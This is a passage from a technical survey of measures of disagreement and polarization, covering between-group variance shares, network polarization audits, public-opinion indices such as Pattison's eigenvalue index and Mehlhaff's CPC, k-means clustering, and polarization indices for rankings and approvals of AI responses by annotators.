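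A compromise from voting theory applies when each group first settles on a single position and sends one delegate. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, looked for delegate weights that would give every individual the same influence. The weights should be proportional to the square root of group size if people's preferences are independent of their group, but weights proportional to group size itself soon become the fair rule if preferences differ along group lines. A developer who reduces each country's answers to one majority label before combining them is in a similar position, so a high between-group share is a reason to return to population weights.

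| Weights in the 90/10 example | Minority's group weight | Overall approval | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shares | 10% | 26% | 17% |
| Square root of group size | 25% | 35% | 30% |
| Stakes, 6 times as high for each minority member | 40% | 44% | 35% |
| Equal weight per group | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| Stakes, 36 times as high for each minority member | 80% | 68% | 26% |

The between-group share peaks at equal weights, because a random pair is then most likely to include one member of each group. Raising the minority's weight beyond that point lowers the share, so a higher share does not mean that the minority has more influence in the analysis. Overall approval keeps rising and passes one half, which could change the developer's decision. Publishing each group's size, average and internal disagreement lets readers apply whichever weights fit their question.

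### Where one group ends and another begins

With population weights, splitting a group into smaller ones can raise the between-group share but never lower it, because differences inside the old group may become differences between the new ones. If each person is a separate group, the share is 100%, as Elbers and colleagues note. More groups raise the share even if membership is unrelated to opinion. If an analyst assigns 100 people to equal groups at random, the expected share is about 1% for two groups, 9% for ten and 49% for fifty.

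When groups are weighted equally, splitting one also gives its members more total weight. Suppose an analyst divides the majority in the 90/10 example into nine regions, each with a tenth of the population and 20% approval. Each of the ten groups now has a weight of 10%, equal to its share of the population, so the between-group share falls from 36% to 17% and overall approval from 50% to 26%. If the analyst instead divides the minority into two halves with 80% approval each, the minority's weight rises to two thirds and overall approval to 60%. Neither split reveals a new difference of opinion, so anyone who uses equal weights needs a reason for choosing these particular groups.

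Broad groups can also hide a split completely. Suppose case A contains 25 each of younger men, younger women, older men and older women. The younger men and older women all say 5, and everyone else says 1. The between-group share is 0% by age or sex alone, because half of each group says 5 and half says 1, but it is 100% by age and sex together.

Prabhakaran and colleagues found a milder version of this among 104 Americans who rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety. The group association index was 0.91 for White raters as a whole, which suggests that they agreed slightly less with each other than with other people. It was 1.26 for White men and 0.75 for White women. White men called conversations safe almost three times as often as unsafe, so combining them with White women hid a distinct pattern. The result for White men remained statistically significant after correction for multiple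 tests, but it came from only nine men, so it is weak evidence about White men in general.

Where group boundaries are drawn can determine the direction of a trend, even if the weights stay the same. Harper and colleagues used a population-weighted measure and found that inequality in life expectancy fell between counties but rose by 9.5% between states. They found no statistical reason to prefer either unit. Comparing states may suit decisions about federal funds distributed by state, while comparing counties may show disadvantaged areas inside healthy states.

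An analyst who tries enough groupings will eventually find one where differences between groups account for a large share of the disagreement. For this reason, Prabhakaran and colleagues limited how many combinations of characteristics they explored. Analysts can also reduce the risk by choosing groups before looking at the answers, based on the decision the data will inform.

### An audit of polarization measures in networks

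The size of the majority can also affect scores that are meant to describe a minority alone. Stępień, Janik and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Polarization Is It?*, tested this for measures of polarization in social networks, where the data include links between people as well as, in most cases, their opinions. They used two criteria for fairness:

- **Measurement invariance:** a majority and a minority that are alike in everything but size and role should get equivalent scores.
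- **Structural exogeneity:** a minority's score should stay the same when only the majority around it changes.

They also required that a measure detect polarization in small groups, because a score that never changes would meet both criteria but be useless.

Most of their evidence comes from simulated networks with two communities, in which people link mainly to others in their own community. To test measurement invariance, they varied the minority's size from a tenth of the majority's to equal to it. To test structural exogeneity, they fixed the minority at 100 people and varied the majority's size from 200 to 2,000, along with how densely its members were linked to each other and to the minority. They scored the minority on its own, so the majority could affect the score only by changing the minority's opinions.

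In one version, opinions were independent of the network. In the other, each person settled on a compromise between a fixed personal view and the opinions of the people they were linked to. The table gives results for seven of the eight scores. The eighth did not vary in these tests, so it could not be evaluated.

| Score | Calculated from | Minority's score minus majority's, in standard deviations | Variation in minority's score explained by the majority, with social influence |
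|---|---|---|---|
| Structural modularity | Links | 1.33 | 0% |
| Esteban–Ray index | Opinions | 0.99 | 7.0% |
| Generalized Euclidean Distance | Both | 0.81 | 8.7% |
| Laplacian energy | Both | 0.43 | 12.6% |
| Network-Weighted Distance | Both | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Assortativity | Both | −0.16 | 4.7% |
| Opinion modularity | Both | −0.20 | 0% |

Five of the eight scores indicated clearly more polarization in the minority than in an equivalent majority, and none indicated less by more than the permitted 0.3 standard deviations. The majority explained more than the permitted 2% of the variation in five scores with social influence, but at most about 1% without it. No measure passed every check. Opinion modularity met both fairness criteria but often failed to detect polarization in minorities a tenth or a fifth of the majority's size. The Esteban–Ray index detected polarization in minorities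 of every size but met neither criterion.

Results on real networks were mixed. In 13 terms of the US House of Representatives, three scores for the minority party fell as the majority grew. The Esteban–Ray index gave the minority less than its expected score in nine of the 13 terms, the opposite of the simulated result. In the European Parliament, Stępień and colleagues found that scores did not clearly depend on the majority's size, but the data contained only four majority sizes.

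Annotators' ratings normally come without a network, and the Esteban–Ray index is the only one of these measures that doesn't need one. In their simulation, Stępień and colleagues found a large gap in the index between the minority and the majority. They attribute the gap to the different distributions of opinion they gave the two communities, so it is not evidence that the formula is biased against small groups. When calculated from shares within each group, the index is the same for any two groups with the same distribution of answers, although estimates from small groups are less precise.

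The effect of social influence could carry over to annotation, because annotators form their views in a society where majorities influence minorities. It is debatable whether that makes a score unfair. Stępień and colleagues say that treating it as a fairness problem is an assumption, and a measure of people's current opinions should arguably reflect those opinions however they formed. The effect they found also depends on one model of influence. If annotators work separately and cannot see each other's answers, the majority at least cannot influence the minority during the task.

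Structural exogeneity is still a useful test for measures that compare groups. The between-group share fails this test when groups are weighted by population. If the majority in the 90/10 example grows from 90 people to 990 with the same views, the share drops from 17% to 2%, even though the minority's answers, the disagreement within the minority (32%) and the 60-point gap between the groups stay the same. Stępień and colleagues recommend reporting the majority's size and density next to any score for a minority, and comparing groups within one network rather than across several. Without a network there is no density to report, but group sizes and weights serve the same purpose.

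## What the measures show about public opinion

Anyone who measures polarization across many survey questions has to decide how much it counts when people who disagree on one question agree on another. Mehlhaff (2023), in *A Group-Based Approach to Measuring Polarization*, examined 322 articles from eight political science journals and found at least 20 different measures. About 57% of the articles used a distance, such as the gap between group averages, and 14% used the variance. These measures can produce different results for the same public, which explains much of a long dispute over whether Americans have become polarized.

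### One index for many questions

The index in *Public Ideological Polarization* (Pattison, 2025) is λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. This matrix is a table with the variance of the answers to each question and the covariance of the answers to each pair of questions. Covariance is positive if people who give high answers to one question tend to give high answers to the other, and 0 if the answers are unrelated.

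To see what this number means, imagine giving each person a total score by adding up their answers, with a positive or negative weight for each question. The largest eigenvalue is the highest variance such a score can have if the squared weights add up to 1. Statisticians call the score with the highest variance the first principal component. The index has two factors:

$$\lambda_1 = \operatorname{tr}\Sigma \times \frac{\lambda_1}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$$

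Here $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the total variance, the sum of the variances of all the questions. The fraction is the concentration, the share of the total variance that lies along a single dimension. The next table shows both for two yes/no questions, with "no" coded as −1 and "yes" as 1.

| Answers of 100 people | Total variance | Concentration | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 for each of the four combinations | 2 | 50% | 1 |
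| 40 yes to both, 40 no to both, 10 for each mixed combination | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 50 yes to both, 50 no to both | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| 20 yes to both, 80 no to both | 1.28 | 100% | 1.28 |

In the top three rows, each question splits people evenly, so measures that treat one question at a time give all three rows the same scores. Only the concentration differs, and it reflects what DiMaggio and colleagues call constraint, meaning how well an opinion on one issue predicts an opinion on another.

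Pattison's index, unlike Flache and Macy's measure, grows with the number of questions. Two equal camps that oppose each other on ten questions score 10, while people who answer each question by coin toss score about 1. The index is therefore suited to tracking one set of questions over time, but not to comparing topics with different numbers of questions.

The index's two factors, total variance and concentration, help to explain why it has changed. In one of Pattison's examples, Americans answer two questions about how far the government should help the sick and the poor. Between 2000 and 2012, the index rose 18%, from 0.50 to 0.59. Total variance rose from 0.70 to 0.76 and concentration from 71% to 78%, so each contributed about half of the increase. By 2024, answers to both questions had shifted towards the same end of the scale. More people were at the extreme, but the public was not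 more divided, so the index was almost unchanged at 0.58.

### Results from the General Social Survey

Pattison sorted questions repeated in the General Social Survey over three decades into eight topics and calculated the index for each. Polarization rose on six of them: abortion, affirmative action, government spending, police and justice, sex and birth control, and welfare. The size of the rise varied widely. The index for affirmative action roughly doubled by its peak, but the index for abortion stayed between about 3.5 and 3.9.

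Polarization did not rise steadily on the other two topics. On free speech, it fell through the 1990s and 2000s, jumped after the 2008 financial crisis and fell sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic. On race, it was flat until a large spike in the early 2020s.

To find the source of these changes, Pattison held one factor at its initial value and let the other change as it did in the data. Most of the increases came from total variance, which he calls general disagreement. Concentration sometimes fell, including for free speech and police. The clearest exception was race, where higher concentration accounted for the entire spike.

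In the terms used here, this is mainly evidence of greater dispersion. Variance can rise without any division into camps. Suppose the answers of 100 people on a five-point scale change from 5, 20, 50, 20 and 5 to 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10. With the scale running from −1 to 1, the variance rises by half, from 0.20 to 0.30, but the histogram still has a single peak in the middle. Pattison argues that on a scale with fixed ends, greater spread must eventually push answers to the extremes. That is true near the maximum variance, which is 1 on this scale, but variance can rise considerably before reaching that point. A single yes/no question is different, because a higher variance always means a more even split.

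Because the index is calculated by topic, the concentration measures whether people's answers about abortion, for example, line up with one another, but not whether those answers line up with their views on welfare or race. Pattison's finding that opinion has not collapsed onto one dimension therefore holds only within topics. Views on different topics could have become more closely linked without affecting any of the eight scores.

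The November 2025 version is a working paper and gives no standard errors, so it is unclear which of the smaller movements exceed sampling error. The survey also has no long-running questions about immigration. Pattison notes that the index is too high on average in very small samples. If 100 people answered ten questions by tossing coins, the index would average about 1.6 instead of 1, because some answers would line up by chance.

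### Polarization inside each party

Unlike the variance of a single question, the largest eigenvalue is not simply the sum of a within-group and a between-group part. Pattison instead takes the average of the parties' own scores, weighted by their size, as the within-party part, and whatever remains of the overall score as the between-party part:

$$\lambda_1 = \sum_g w_g\,\lambda_{1,g} + \text{between-party part}$$

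The between-party part grows when the parties' average positions move apart and shrinks when their members disagree about different things. It can be negative. Suppose Democrats split evenly between −1 and 1 on one question and all choose 0 on another, while Republicans do the reverse. Each party scores 1, but if the parties are the same size, the whole population scores only 0.5 because each question divides only one party. The between-party part is therefore −0.5.

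Pattison found that polarization within parties was often about as high as in the whole public and sometimes higher. Democrats were more divided on police, race and affirmative action, and more united on welfare and spending. Republicans were divided on spending and sex but united on police, race and affirmative action.

The sources of change over time varied by topic. The trends in affirmative action, free speech and police came entirely from disagreement within parties, while those in race and welfare came entirely from differences between them. For spending, disagreement within parties accounted for the movements in the 1990s and after 2008, but differences between parties accounted for the increase during the pandemic. Other characteristics, such as sex, race, age and region, explained little of most trends, although education and religion explained a large part of the rise on abortion.

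Each survey asked different people, so these results cannot distinguish people who changed their minds from people who changed party. If a Democrat with conservative views on policing becomes a Republican, both parties may become more united and move further apart, even though nobody has changed their mind about policing. Pattison suggests following the same people over time and counting them in the party they started with. Another approach is to ignore party labels and group people by their answers.

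### The cluster-polarization coefficient

Mehlhaff's cluster-polarization coefficient (CPC) works with either given or found groups. It is the between-group share of variance, added up over all the questions:

$$\text{CPC} = 1 - \frac{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \sum_j (x_{ij}-\mu_{kj})^2}{\sum_i \sum_j (x_{ij}-\mu_j)^2}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person *i*'s answer to question *j*, $\mu_{kj}$ is the average answer in group *k*, and $\mu_j$ is the overall average.

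Mehlhaff compares the coefficient with the two most common measures on four simulated distributions, each with two groups:

| Groups | Gap between averages | Variance | CPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close together, loose | 4.1 | 8.3 | 0.50 |
| Close together, tight | 4.0 | 4.3 | 0.94 |
| Far apart, loose | 9.9 | 28.7 | 0.86 |
| Far apart, tight | 10.0 | 25.1 | 0.99 |

When the groups become more united, the gap hardly changes and the variance falls, but the CPC rises. The CPC is also higher for the tight groups that are close together than for the loose groups that are far apart, even though the gap between the tight groups is less than half as large. Like the between-group share for one question, the CPC is a ratio, so reports should give the size of the gap alongside it.

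In a validation exercise, Mehlhaff asked 495 online workers to compare pairs of graphs and say which was more polarized. The CPC's ranking of the 50 distributions correlated at 0.95 with the workers' ranking, against 0.21 for the gap and about 0 for the variance. However, Mehlhaff's instructions defined polarization for the workers as distance between parties and similarity within them. The exercise therefore shows that the CPC captures this definition well, but it does not show that people would choose the definition themselves.

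In small samples the coefficient is too high, because random differences between groups count as polarization. Mehlhaff's corrected version is

$$\text{CPC}_{\text{adj}} = 1-(1-\text{CPC})\,\frac{N-J}{N-JK}$$

where *J* is the number of questions, *K* the number of groups and *N* the number of observations. It matters what counts as an observation. If 100 people answer ten questions and an analyst assigns them to two groups at random, the uncorrected coefficient averages about 0.01. The corrected one averages 0 if *N* counts all 1,000 answers. If *N* counts the 100 people, it averages about −0.11, so the correction is far too strong.

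Mehlhaff applied the CPC to estimates of political elites' ideology in six countries and compared the results with experts' placement of the parties. According to the experts, polarization was low in Italy and Germany, higher in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, and highest in Spain. The CPC gave the same three tiers, although it placed Spain much closer to the Netherlands than the experts did. Variance and the gap between averages both ranked the United States as the least polarized country and Italy as the second most polarized, even though Italian positions formed almost a single peak.

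For the general public, Mehlhaff used surveys in which people rate how warmly they feel towards each party. These ratings measure affective polarization, not how much people disagree on issues. In countries with a higher CPC, more people said they felt very close to their party, but the relationship was negative for the other two measures. A researcher could reach opposite conclusions about party attachment depending on the measure.

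### Two clusters from survey answers

Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, also use groups found from the answers. In its simplest form, k-means begins with two arbitrary centres, assigns each person to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats this until the clusters stop changing. Young and colleagues first standardize the answers and reduce them to three dimensions, then run k-means from 1,000 random starting points and keep the best result. They return to the original questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, to calculate three scores:

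- **Separation** is the distance between the two clusters' average answers, averaged over the questions.
- **Dispersion**, in their narrower sense, is the average distance between people's answers and the average of their own cluster.
- **Equality-of-Size** is the entropy of the two clusters' shares. It is 1 for a 50–50 split and approaches 0 as one cluster becomes very small.

Polarization is highest when separation and equality are high and dispersion within clusters is low. For the three example cases, the scores are:

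| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Dispersion within clusters | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Equality-of-Size | 1 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

Young and colleagues do not combine the three scores, because they see no principled way to decide how much separation would offset a given amount of dispersion within clusters.

The analysis covers 14 questions from ten waves of the American National Election Studies, on social issues, economic issues and inequality affecting African Americans. Between 1988 and 2024, separation rose from 0.22 to 0.36, while the other two scores hardly changed. Almost all of the increase occurred between 2008 and 2020, after which separation fell slightly. The left-leaning cluster moved further left on average, and the right-leaning cluster barely moved.

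The two clusters moved apart on all 14 questions. They moved in opposite directions on half of the questions, and in the same direction but at different speeds on the rest. Their average positions on abortion were almost the same in 1988 but far apart by 2024.

This is compatible with Pattison's results on abortion, where the total variance fell sharply after about 2010, and it would be compatible even if the surveys had asked the same questions. Americans' views on abortion can become less dispersed overall while becoming more closely tied to their views on other issues. Pattison's index for abortion would detect only the first change, while k-means on all 14 questions is sensitive to the second.

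For other countries, Young and colleagues used 247 national samples from 105 countries, collected between 1999 and 2022. In countries with at least two samples, separation between clusters rose by an average of 0.0008 a year, but dispersion within clusters rose by 0.0005, and the clusters did not clearly become more or less equal in size. They conclude that there is no clear evidence that polarization is rising worldwide.

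Cultural questions, such as whether abortion or homosexuality can be justified, divided the clusters most. Countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, typically had a large conservative cluster and a small liberal one. In more developed countries the clusters were closer in size, and in the most developed ones the liberal cluster was usually larger.

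No country characteristic was associated with more polarization on all three scores. Countries with greater ethnic fractionalization had clusters that were further apart but less united and less equal in size. Countries with greater wealth inequality had more disagreement within clusters. Young and colleagues argue that the higher variance of economic opinions in unequal countries reduces polarization, because it divides people who agree on cultural issues. An earlier study had treated this variance as polarization. These findings are correlations and do not show what causes polarization.

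### Clusters without camps

K-means always returns the number of clusters the analyst asks for. It minimizes the variance within those clusters, which is the same as maximizing the uncorrected CPC on the data it receives. Using the CPC to prove that the clusters are real is therefore circular.

The next table shows the CPC for one question when a large population with no camps is divided in the best possible way into two, three or four groups.

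| Number of groups | Bell curve | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Mehlhaff's correction does not solve this problem, because it assumes the groups are known in advance and has almost no effect in large samples. In the comparison of six countries, scores ranged from about 0.7 to 0.9. Germany had two clusters and Spain had three, so part of Spain's lead could come from the extra cluster. Mehlhaff warns that clustering methods sometimes suggest different numbers of groups, which changes the coefficient.

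Separation has the same weakness. Suppose that one underlying attitude determined how Americans answered all 14 questions, and that it followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.225. Splitting the curve in the middle would give a separation of 0.36, the same as in 2024. The rise since 1988 is good evidence that opinions have become more widely spread, more closely aligned across issues, or both, but it does not show that the middle has emptied. Young and colleagues acknowledge that k-means puts everyone in a cluster, including people who would not place themselves on either side.

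Analysts often choose the number of groups with an elbow plot, which shows how much variance remains within groups as the number of groups increases. They look for the point after which adding groups makes little difference. For data that follow a bell curve, the remaining variance falls from 100% with one group to 36% with two, 19% with three and 12% with four. The plot bends most sharply at two groups, even though the data have only one peak.

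The opinion groups found in a survey can depend on many decisions by the analyst. In *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data*, Dinkelberg, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2021) linked respondents to the 2016 American National Election Study who gave similar answers to eight political questions, lowering the required similarity until the network connected at least 80% of people. Their algorithm first separated 41 people from the other 2,673. An analyst who stopped there would have reported one large group and a few outliers. Because one group was so small, the researchers ran the algorithm again on the larger group, which split into 1,818 and 855 people. One of these groups consisted mostly of Democrats and the other mostly of Republicans, which is evidence that the split reflects a real political difference.

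Several checks make found groups more credible:

- **Compare the score with a population that has no camps.** An analyst can simulate answers from a single bell curve with the same averages, variances and correlations as the survey, round them to the survey's scale and cluster them in the same way. For a bell curve in many dimensions, the expected CPC with two groups is 0.64 times Pattison's concentration. If the concentration is 50%, two clusters will therefore reach about 0.32 without any camps.
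- **Shuffle the answers.** Randomly reassigning the answers to each question among the respondents keeps every histogram the same but breaks the links between questions. For two equal camps that oppose each other on ten requests, the CPC falls from 1 to about 0.1 in a large sample. For coin-tossers, it is about 0.1 both before and after. Dinkelberg and colleagues shuffle one question at a time to find which questions matter most to the groups.
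- **Look for a gap between the clusters.** Each person's score on the first principal component can be drawn as a histogram, and the measures for detecting a second peak then apply. Shuffling cannot replace this check, because answers can be closely linked without forming separate camps.
- **Allow people to belong to neither cluster.** Young and colleagues suggest trying algorithms that leave some people unassigned, or that give each person a probability of belonging to each cluster.

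Groups found in the data are still useful when they fail these checks. For example, dividing a continuous range of opinion into a left and a right half can be a convenient way to describe it, as long as nobody presents the halves as opposing camps.

### Polarized or only sorted?

In *Culture War?* (2005), the political scientists Fiorina, Abrams and Pope argued that the American public had not polarized. As Mehlhaff recounts, they accepted that Democrats and Republicans had moved further apart, but attributed this mostly to sorting, in which people match their party to their opinions (or their opinions to their party) without becoming more extreme. To see how much sorting can change, suppose that 100 people split evenly on a yes/no question and belong to two parties of 50.

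| | Before sorting | After sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who say yes | 60% | 90% |
| Republicans who say yes | 40% | 10% |
| Gap between the parties | 20 points | 80 points |
| Between-party share of variance | 4% | 64% |
| Variance in the whole public | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If 15 people on each side change party, the gap quadruples although nobody has changed their mind. The variance, Pattison's index and any clusters found from the answers all stay the same.

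Abramowitz and Saunders replied to Fiorina and his co-authors in *Is Polarization a Myth?* (2008). According to Mehlhaff, they described polarization as distance between the parties, but their most convincing evidence was that Republicans increasingly held conservative positions on many issues at once and Democrats liberal ones. This is evidence of constraint and of greater unity within parties. Young and colleagues report that Fiorina instead counted how many people chose the middle of the scale or said they did not know, and took a low share as a sign of polarization. They object that the share would also be low if everybody held the same firm opinion.

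Ojer and colleagues (2025) placed survey respondents in a two-dimensional space of policy opinions. Pattison reports that they interpreted the growing distance between Democrats and Republicans as evidence of increasing polarization. But sorting alone can increase the distance between parties, so the earlier objection applies here too.

| Source of the claim | What it measures | Can sorting alone change it? |
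|---|---|---|
| Fiorina | Share of middle and "don't know" answers | No |
| Abramowitz and Saunders | Consistency of opinions across issues | Only within parties |
| Ojer and colleagues | Distance between party supporters | Yes |
| Pattison, overall index | Variance and alignment within a topic | No |
| Pattison, split by party | Disagreement within and between parties | Yes |
| Young and colleagues | Distance between clusters found from answers | No |

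The table assumes that people sort by changing party. If they instead change their opinions to fit their party, their opinions on different issues can become more closely aligned, and any of these measures may change.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. In a later book, Mehlhaff counts sorting as a form of polarization because it makes parties more united, even if nobody becomes more extreme. This is reasonable for studying conflict between parties, since united parties are less likely to compromise, but sorting is irrelevant to whether Americans' preferences differ more than they used to.

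Newer evidence suggests that sorting is only part of the explanation. Young and colleagues found that the clusters moved apart and that their members increasingly identified with the expected party. Pattison's overall index also rose on most topics, and people changing party to match their views cannot account for that rise.

The two studies disagree about when the change began. Pattison finds increases from the 1990s, while Young and colleagues find little change in separation before 2008. Disagreement within single topics may have grown before people divided along the same lines across many topics, although the studies also used different surveys and questions. If the later date is right for these broader divisions, Fiorina and his co-authors could have been right in 2005, before the public changed.

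## Rankings and choices between two responses

A person who ranks several AI responses decides, for every pair, whether the first is better than the second. Each decision is a yes/no answer, so measures for yes/no questions extend to rankings. However, the answers in a ranking depend on one another, because anyone who puts response *a* above *b* and *b* above *c* must also put *a* above *c*.

The Kendall distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of responses that appear in different orders in the two rankings. If *abc* means that *a* is first and *c* last, the distance between *abc* and *acb* is 1, because only *b* and *c* change places. The distance between *abc* and *cba* is 3, the maximum for three responses. For *m* responses the maximum is *m*(*m* − 1)/2. Some authors call this the swap distance, because it equals the minimum number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn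 one ranking into the other.

Each pair of responses adds 1 to the distance between two people if they disagree about it and 0 if they agree. The average distance between two people drawn at random is therefore the sum of their chances of disagreeing about each pair:

$$\bar{d} = \sum_{\{a,b\}} 2p_{ab}(1-p_{ab})$$

Here $p_{ab}$ is the share of people who prefer *a* to *b*, and each term is the pairwise disagreement on one yes/no question. If 70 people rank *abc* and 30 rank *bac*, the two groups disagree only about *a* and *b*, so the average distance is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

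### An index built from pairs

Can, Ozkes and Storcken (2015), in *Measuring polarization in preferences*, also work pair by pair. Their index is

$$\Psi = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{\{a,b\}} \bigl(1-|2p_{ab}-1|\bigr)$$

The term for each pair is twice the share of people on the smaller side, and the index is the average of these terms over all pairs. A 50–50 split on a pair gives a term of 1, a 60–40 split gives 0.8 and a 90–10 split gives 0.2.

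They proved that this is the only index that satisfies four conditions. It must run from 0, when everyone gives the same ranking, to 1, when half the people give one ranking and the other half give its reverse (regularity). Renaming the responses must not change it (neutrality), and neither must copying the whole population (replication invariance). The fourth condition is support independence. When a person swaps two neighbouring responses and so joins the majority on that pair, the index must change by an amount that, for a given pair, doesn't depend on the size of the majority or on how people rank the other responses. Neutrality then makes this amount the same for every pair.

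Support independence determines how much small minorities count. With 100 people, each additional dissenter on a pair adds 0.02 to that pair's term until the split is even. With pairwise disagreement, doubled so that its maximum is also 1, the first dissenter adds about 0.04 and the fiftieth adds only 0.0004. A 90–10 split scores 0.2 on the first measure and 0.36 on the second.

*Generalized Measures of Polarization in Preferences* (Can, Ozkes and Storcken, 2017) presents an index in which some pairs can count more than others. A developer could give more weight to a choice between refusing and complying than to a choice between two wordings of the same refusal. The weighted index follows from regularity and additivity. Additivity means that if the majorities in two groups never favour opposite sides of any pair, the combined population's score is the average of the two groups' scores, weighted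 by group size.

### One central ranking or two

Suppose people rank three responses. In an even mix, all six possible rankings are equally common. In a population with two camps, half the people rank *abc* and half rank *cba*. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so both have an average distance of 1.5 and a score of 1 on the index of Can and colleagues. Any measure that uses only the pair shares gives both populations the same value.

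Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* that such an index measures disagreement, not polarization. They start instead with the central ranking, the one with the smallest average distance to everybody's rankings. They then look for the best two central rankings, counting each person towards the nearer one, then the best three, and so on.

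The six rankings of three responses form a ring in which neighbours differ by one swap: *abc*, *acb*, *cab*, *cba*, *bca*, *bac* and back to *abc*. In the even mix, every ranking is an equally good centre, with an average distance of 1.5. With two centres on opposite sides of the ring, such as *abc* and *cba*, a third of the people are at a centre and the rest are one swap away, so the average falls to 0.67. In the population with two camps, the average falls from 1.5 to 0 because each camp has its own centre.

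Let $K_k$ be the average distance with *k* central rankings, *M* the maximum distance between two rankings, and *n* the number of people. Faliszewski and colleagues define

$$\text{Polarization} = \frac{2(K_1-K_2)}{M}, \qquad \text{Diversity} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{K_k}{k}$$

Their agreement index is 1 minus the index of Can and colleagues.

| | Even mix | Two camps |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between two people | 1.5 | 1.5 |
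| Average distance to one central ranking | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average distance to the nearer of two | 0.67 | 0 |
| Agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Diversity | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Polarization | 0.56 | 1 |

If the majority preferences are consistent with a single ranking, $2K_1/M$ equals the index of Can and colleagues, and the polarization index equals their index minus the disagreement that remains after the population splits into two groups. If 80 people rank *abc* and 20 rank *cba*, no disagreement remains after the split, so both indices are 0.4.

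The even mix scores as high as 0.56 despite having no camps because splitting any population in two makes it easier to summarize, just as k-means finds two clusters in a bell curve. This effect shrinks as the number of items grows. Faliszewski and colleagues report that an even mix of all rankings scores 0.23 with 8 items, 0.13 with 20 and 0.02 with 500. Scores for lists of different lengths are therefore not comparable, and an analyst should report the even mix's score for the same number of responses alongside the result.

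The index also measures only division into two camps. Suppose that a third of people rank *abc*, a third *bca* and a third *cab*. The average distance is 1.33 with one central ranking and 0.67 with two, which gives a polarization score of 0.44. These three camps score lower than the even mix, although everyone within each camp agrees. Comparing two central rankings with three would reveal the camps, because the average distance falls to 0 with three.

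Finding the exact central ranking is computationally hard for long lists, even with only four people. It is easy for three or four responses, because four responses have only 24 possible rankings and 276 pairs of rankings to try as centres. Eight responses have 40,320 rankings. One shortcut is to consider only rankings that somebody gave. The total distance is then at most twice the minimum.

Faliszewski and colleagues tested the indices on 292 artificial elections, each with 8 candidates and 96 voters. Each index had a correlation above 0.9 with closeness to the extreme case it was designed to detect (full agreement, two opposite camps or an even mix). This confirms that the indices behave as intended, but not that people would judge polarization in the same way. Koudenburg and colleagues addressed that question for rating scales by surveying experts.

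### Approvals

When people approve or reject each item separately, any comparison of their answers has to account for how many items they approve. Two people who each approve half the items at random give the same answer on about 50% of them, while two who each approve a quarter at random agree on about 63%, only because they share more rejections.

Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections*, correct for this by using the correlation between two people's answers, which is about 0 in both of these cases. It is 1 if two people approve exactly the same items and −1 if each approves exactly what the other rejects. Three indices follow:

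- **Agreement** is the average correlation between two people.
- **Diversity** is 1 minus the average agreement that remains within groups when the analyst divides people into one, two, three, four and five groups.
- **Polarization** is the increase in agreement when the analyst divides people into the two most like-minded groups.

If half the people approve one half of the items and the other people approve the rest, splitting them into those two groups raises agreement from 0 to 1, so polarization is 1. Three equal camps that approve separate thirds of the items score 0.50, and four camps score 0.33. In a simulation where 60 people each approved each of 60 items at random with probability one half, the score was 0.05.

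Most of the real elections that Faliszewski and colleagues examined had low polarization and more diversity than agreement. French presidential elections were relatively polarized. Polarization was particularly low on Pol.is, an online platform where users approve one another's comments. The researchers suggest this may be because the users were jointly looking for a right answer. They also suggest that votes on city budgets may look diverse partly because residents can approve only a few projects.

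The correlation is a poor choice for short lists of AI responses. It is undefined for someone who approves everything or nothing, and Faliszewski and colleagues set it to 1 in those cases. If half the annotators approved all three responses and the other half approved none, the index would show perfect agreement. Approving everything or nothing is rare on a list of 60 items but common on a list of three. At the 65% approval rate in Chua and colleagues' data, about 32% of participants would approve all three responses or none if they judged each response independently.

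Another index in the same paper avoids this problem. It is twice the standard deviation of the share of items on which two people differ, or the square root of Flache and Macy's measure scaled to run from 0 to 1. It equals 1 when half the annotators approve everything and the other half approve nothing. It also counts a shared rejection as agreement, which suits AI output because two annotators who both find a response unacceptable agree about it.

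### Which response divides people

A score for the whole population doesn't identify the responses that cause the division. Divisiveness does this for one response at a time. Colley, Grandi and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation*, calculate it for a response *a* as follows:

1. Choose another response *b* and separate the people who prefer *a* to *b* from those who prefer *b* to *a*.
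2. In each group, calculate the average share of the other responses that people rank below *a*. This is the normalized Borda score, which is 1 if everyone puts *a* first and 0 if everyone puts it last.
3. Take the difference between the two groups' scores.
4. Repeat this for every other response and average the results.

They also add a weight for group size:

$$\text{Div}(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a}\bigl[4p_{ab}(1-p_{ab})\bigr]^{\beta}\,\bigl|s_{a \succ b}(a)-s_{b \succ a}(a)\bigr|$$

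Here $s_{a \succ b}(a)$ is the score of *a* among people who prefer *a* to *b*. The exponent β (α in the paper) runs from 0, which ignores group size, to 1, which makes the measure resemble the Esteban–Ray index. If either group is empty, the difference counts as 0.

In the two-camp population, *a* and *c* each have a divisiveness of 1 because half the people rank them first and the other half rank them last. Response *b* has a divisiveness of 0 because everyone ranks it second, even though every pair that includes *b* splits 50–50. In the even mix, all three responses score 0.67. The average score is 0.67 in both populations, so an analyst has to look at the individual scores to tell them apart.

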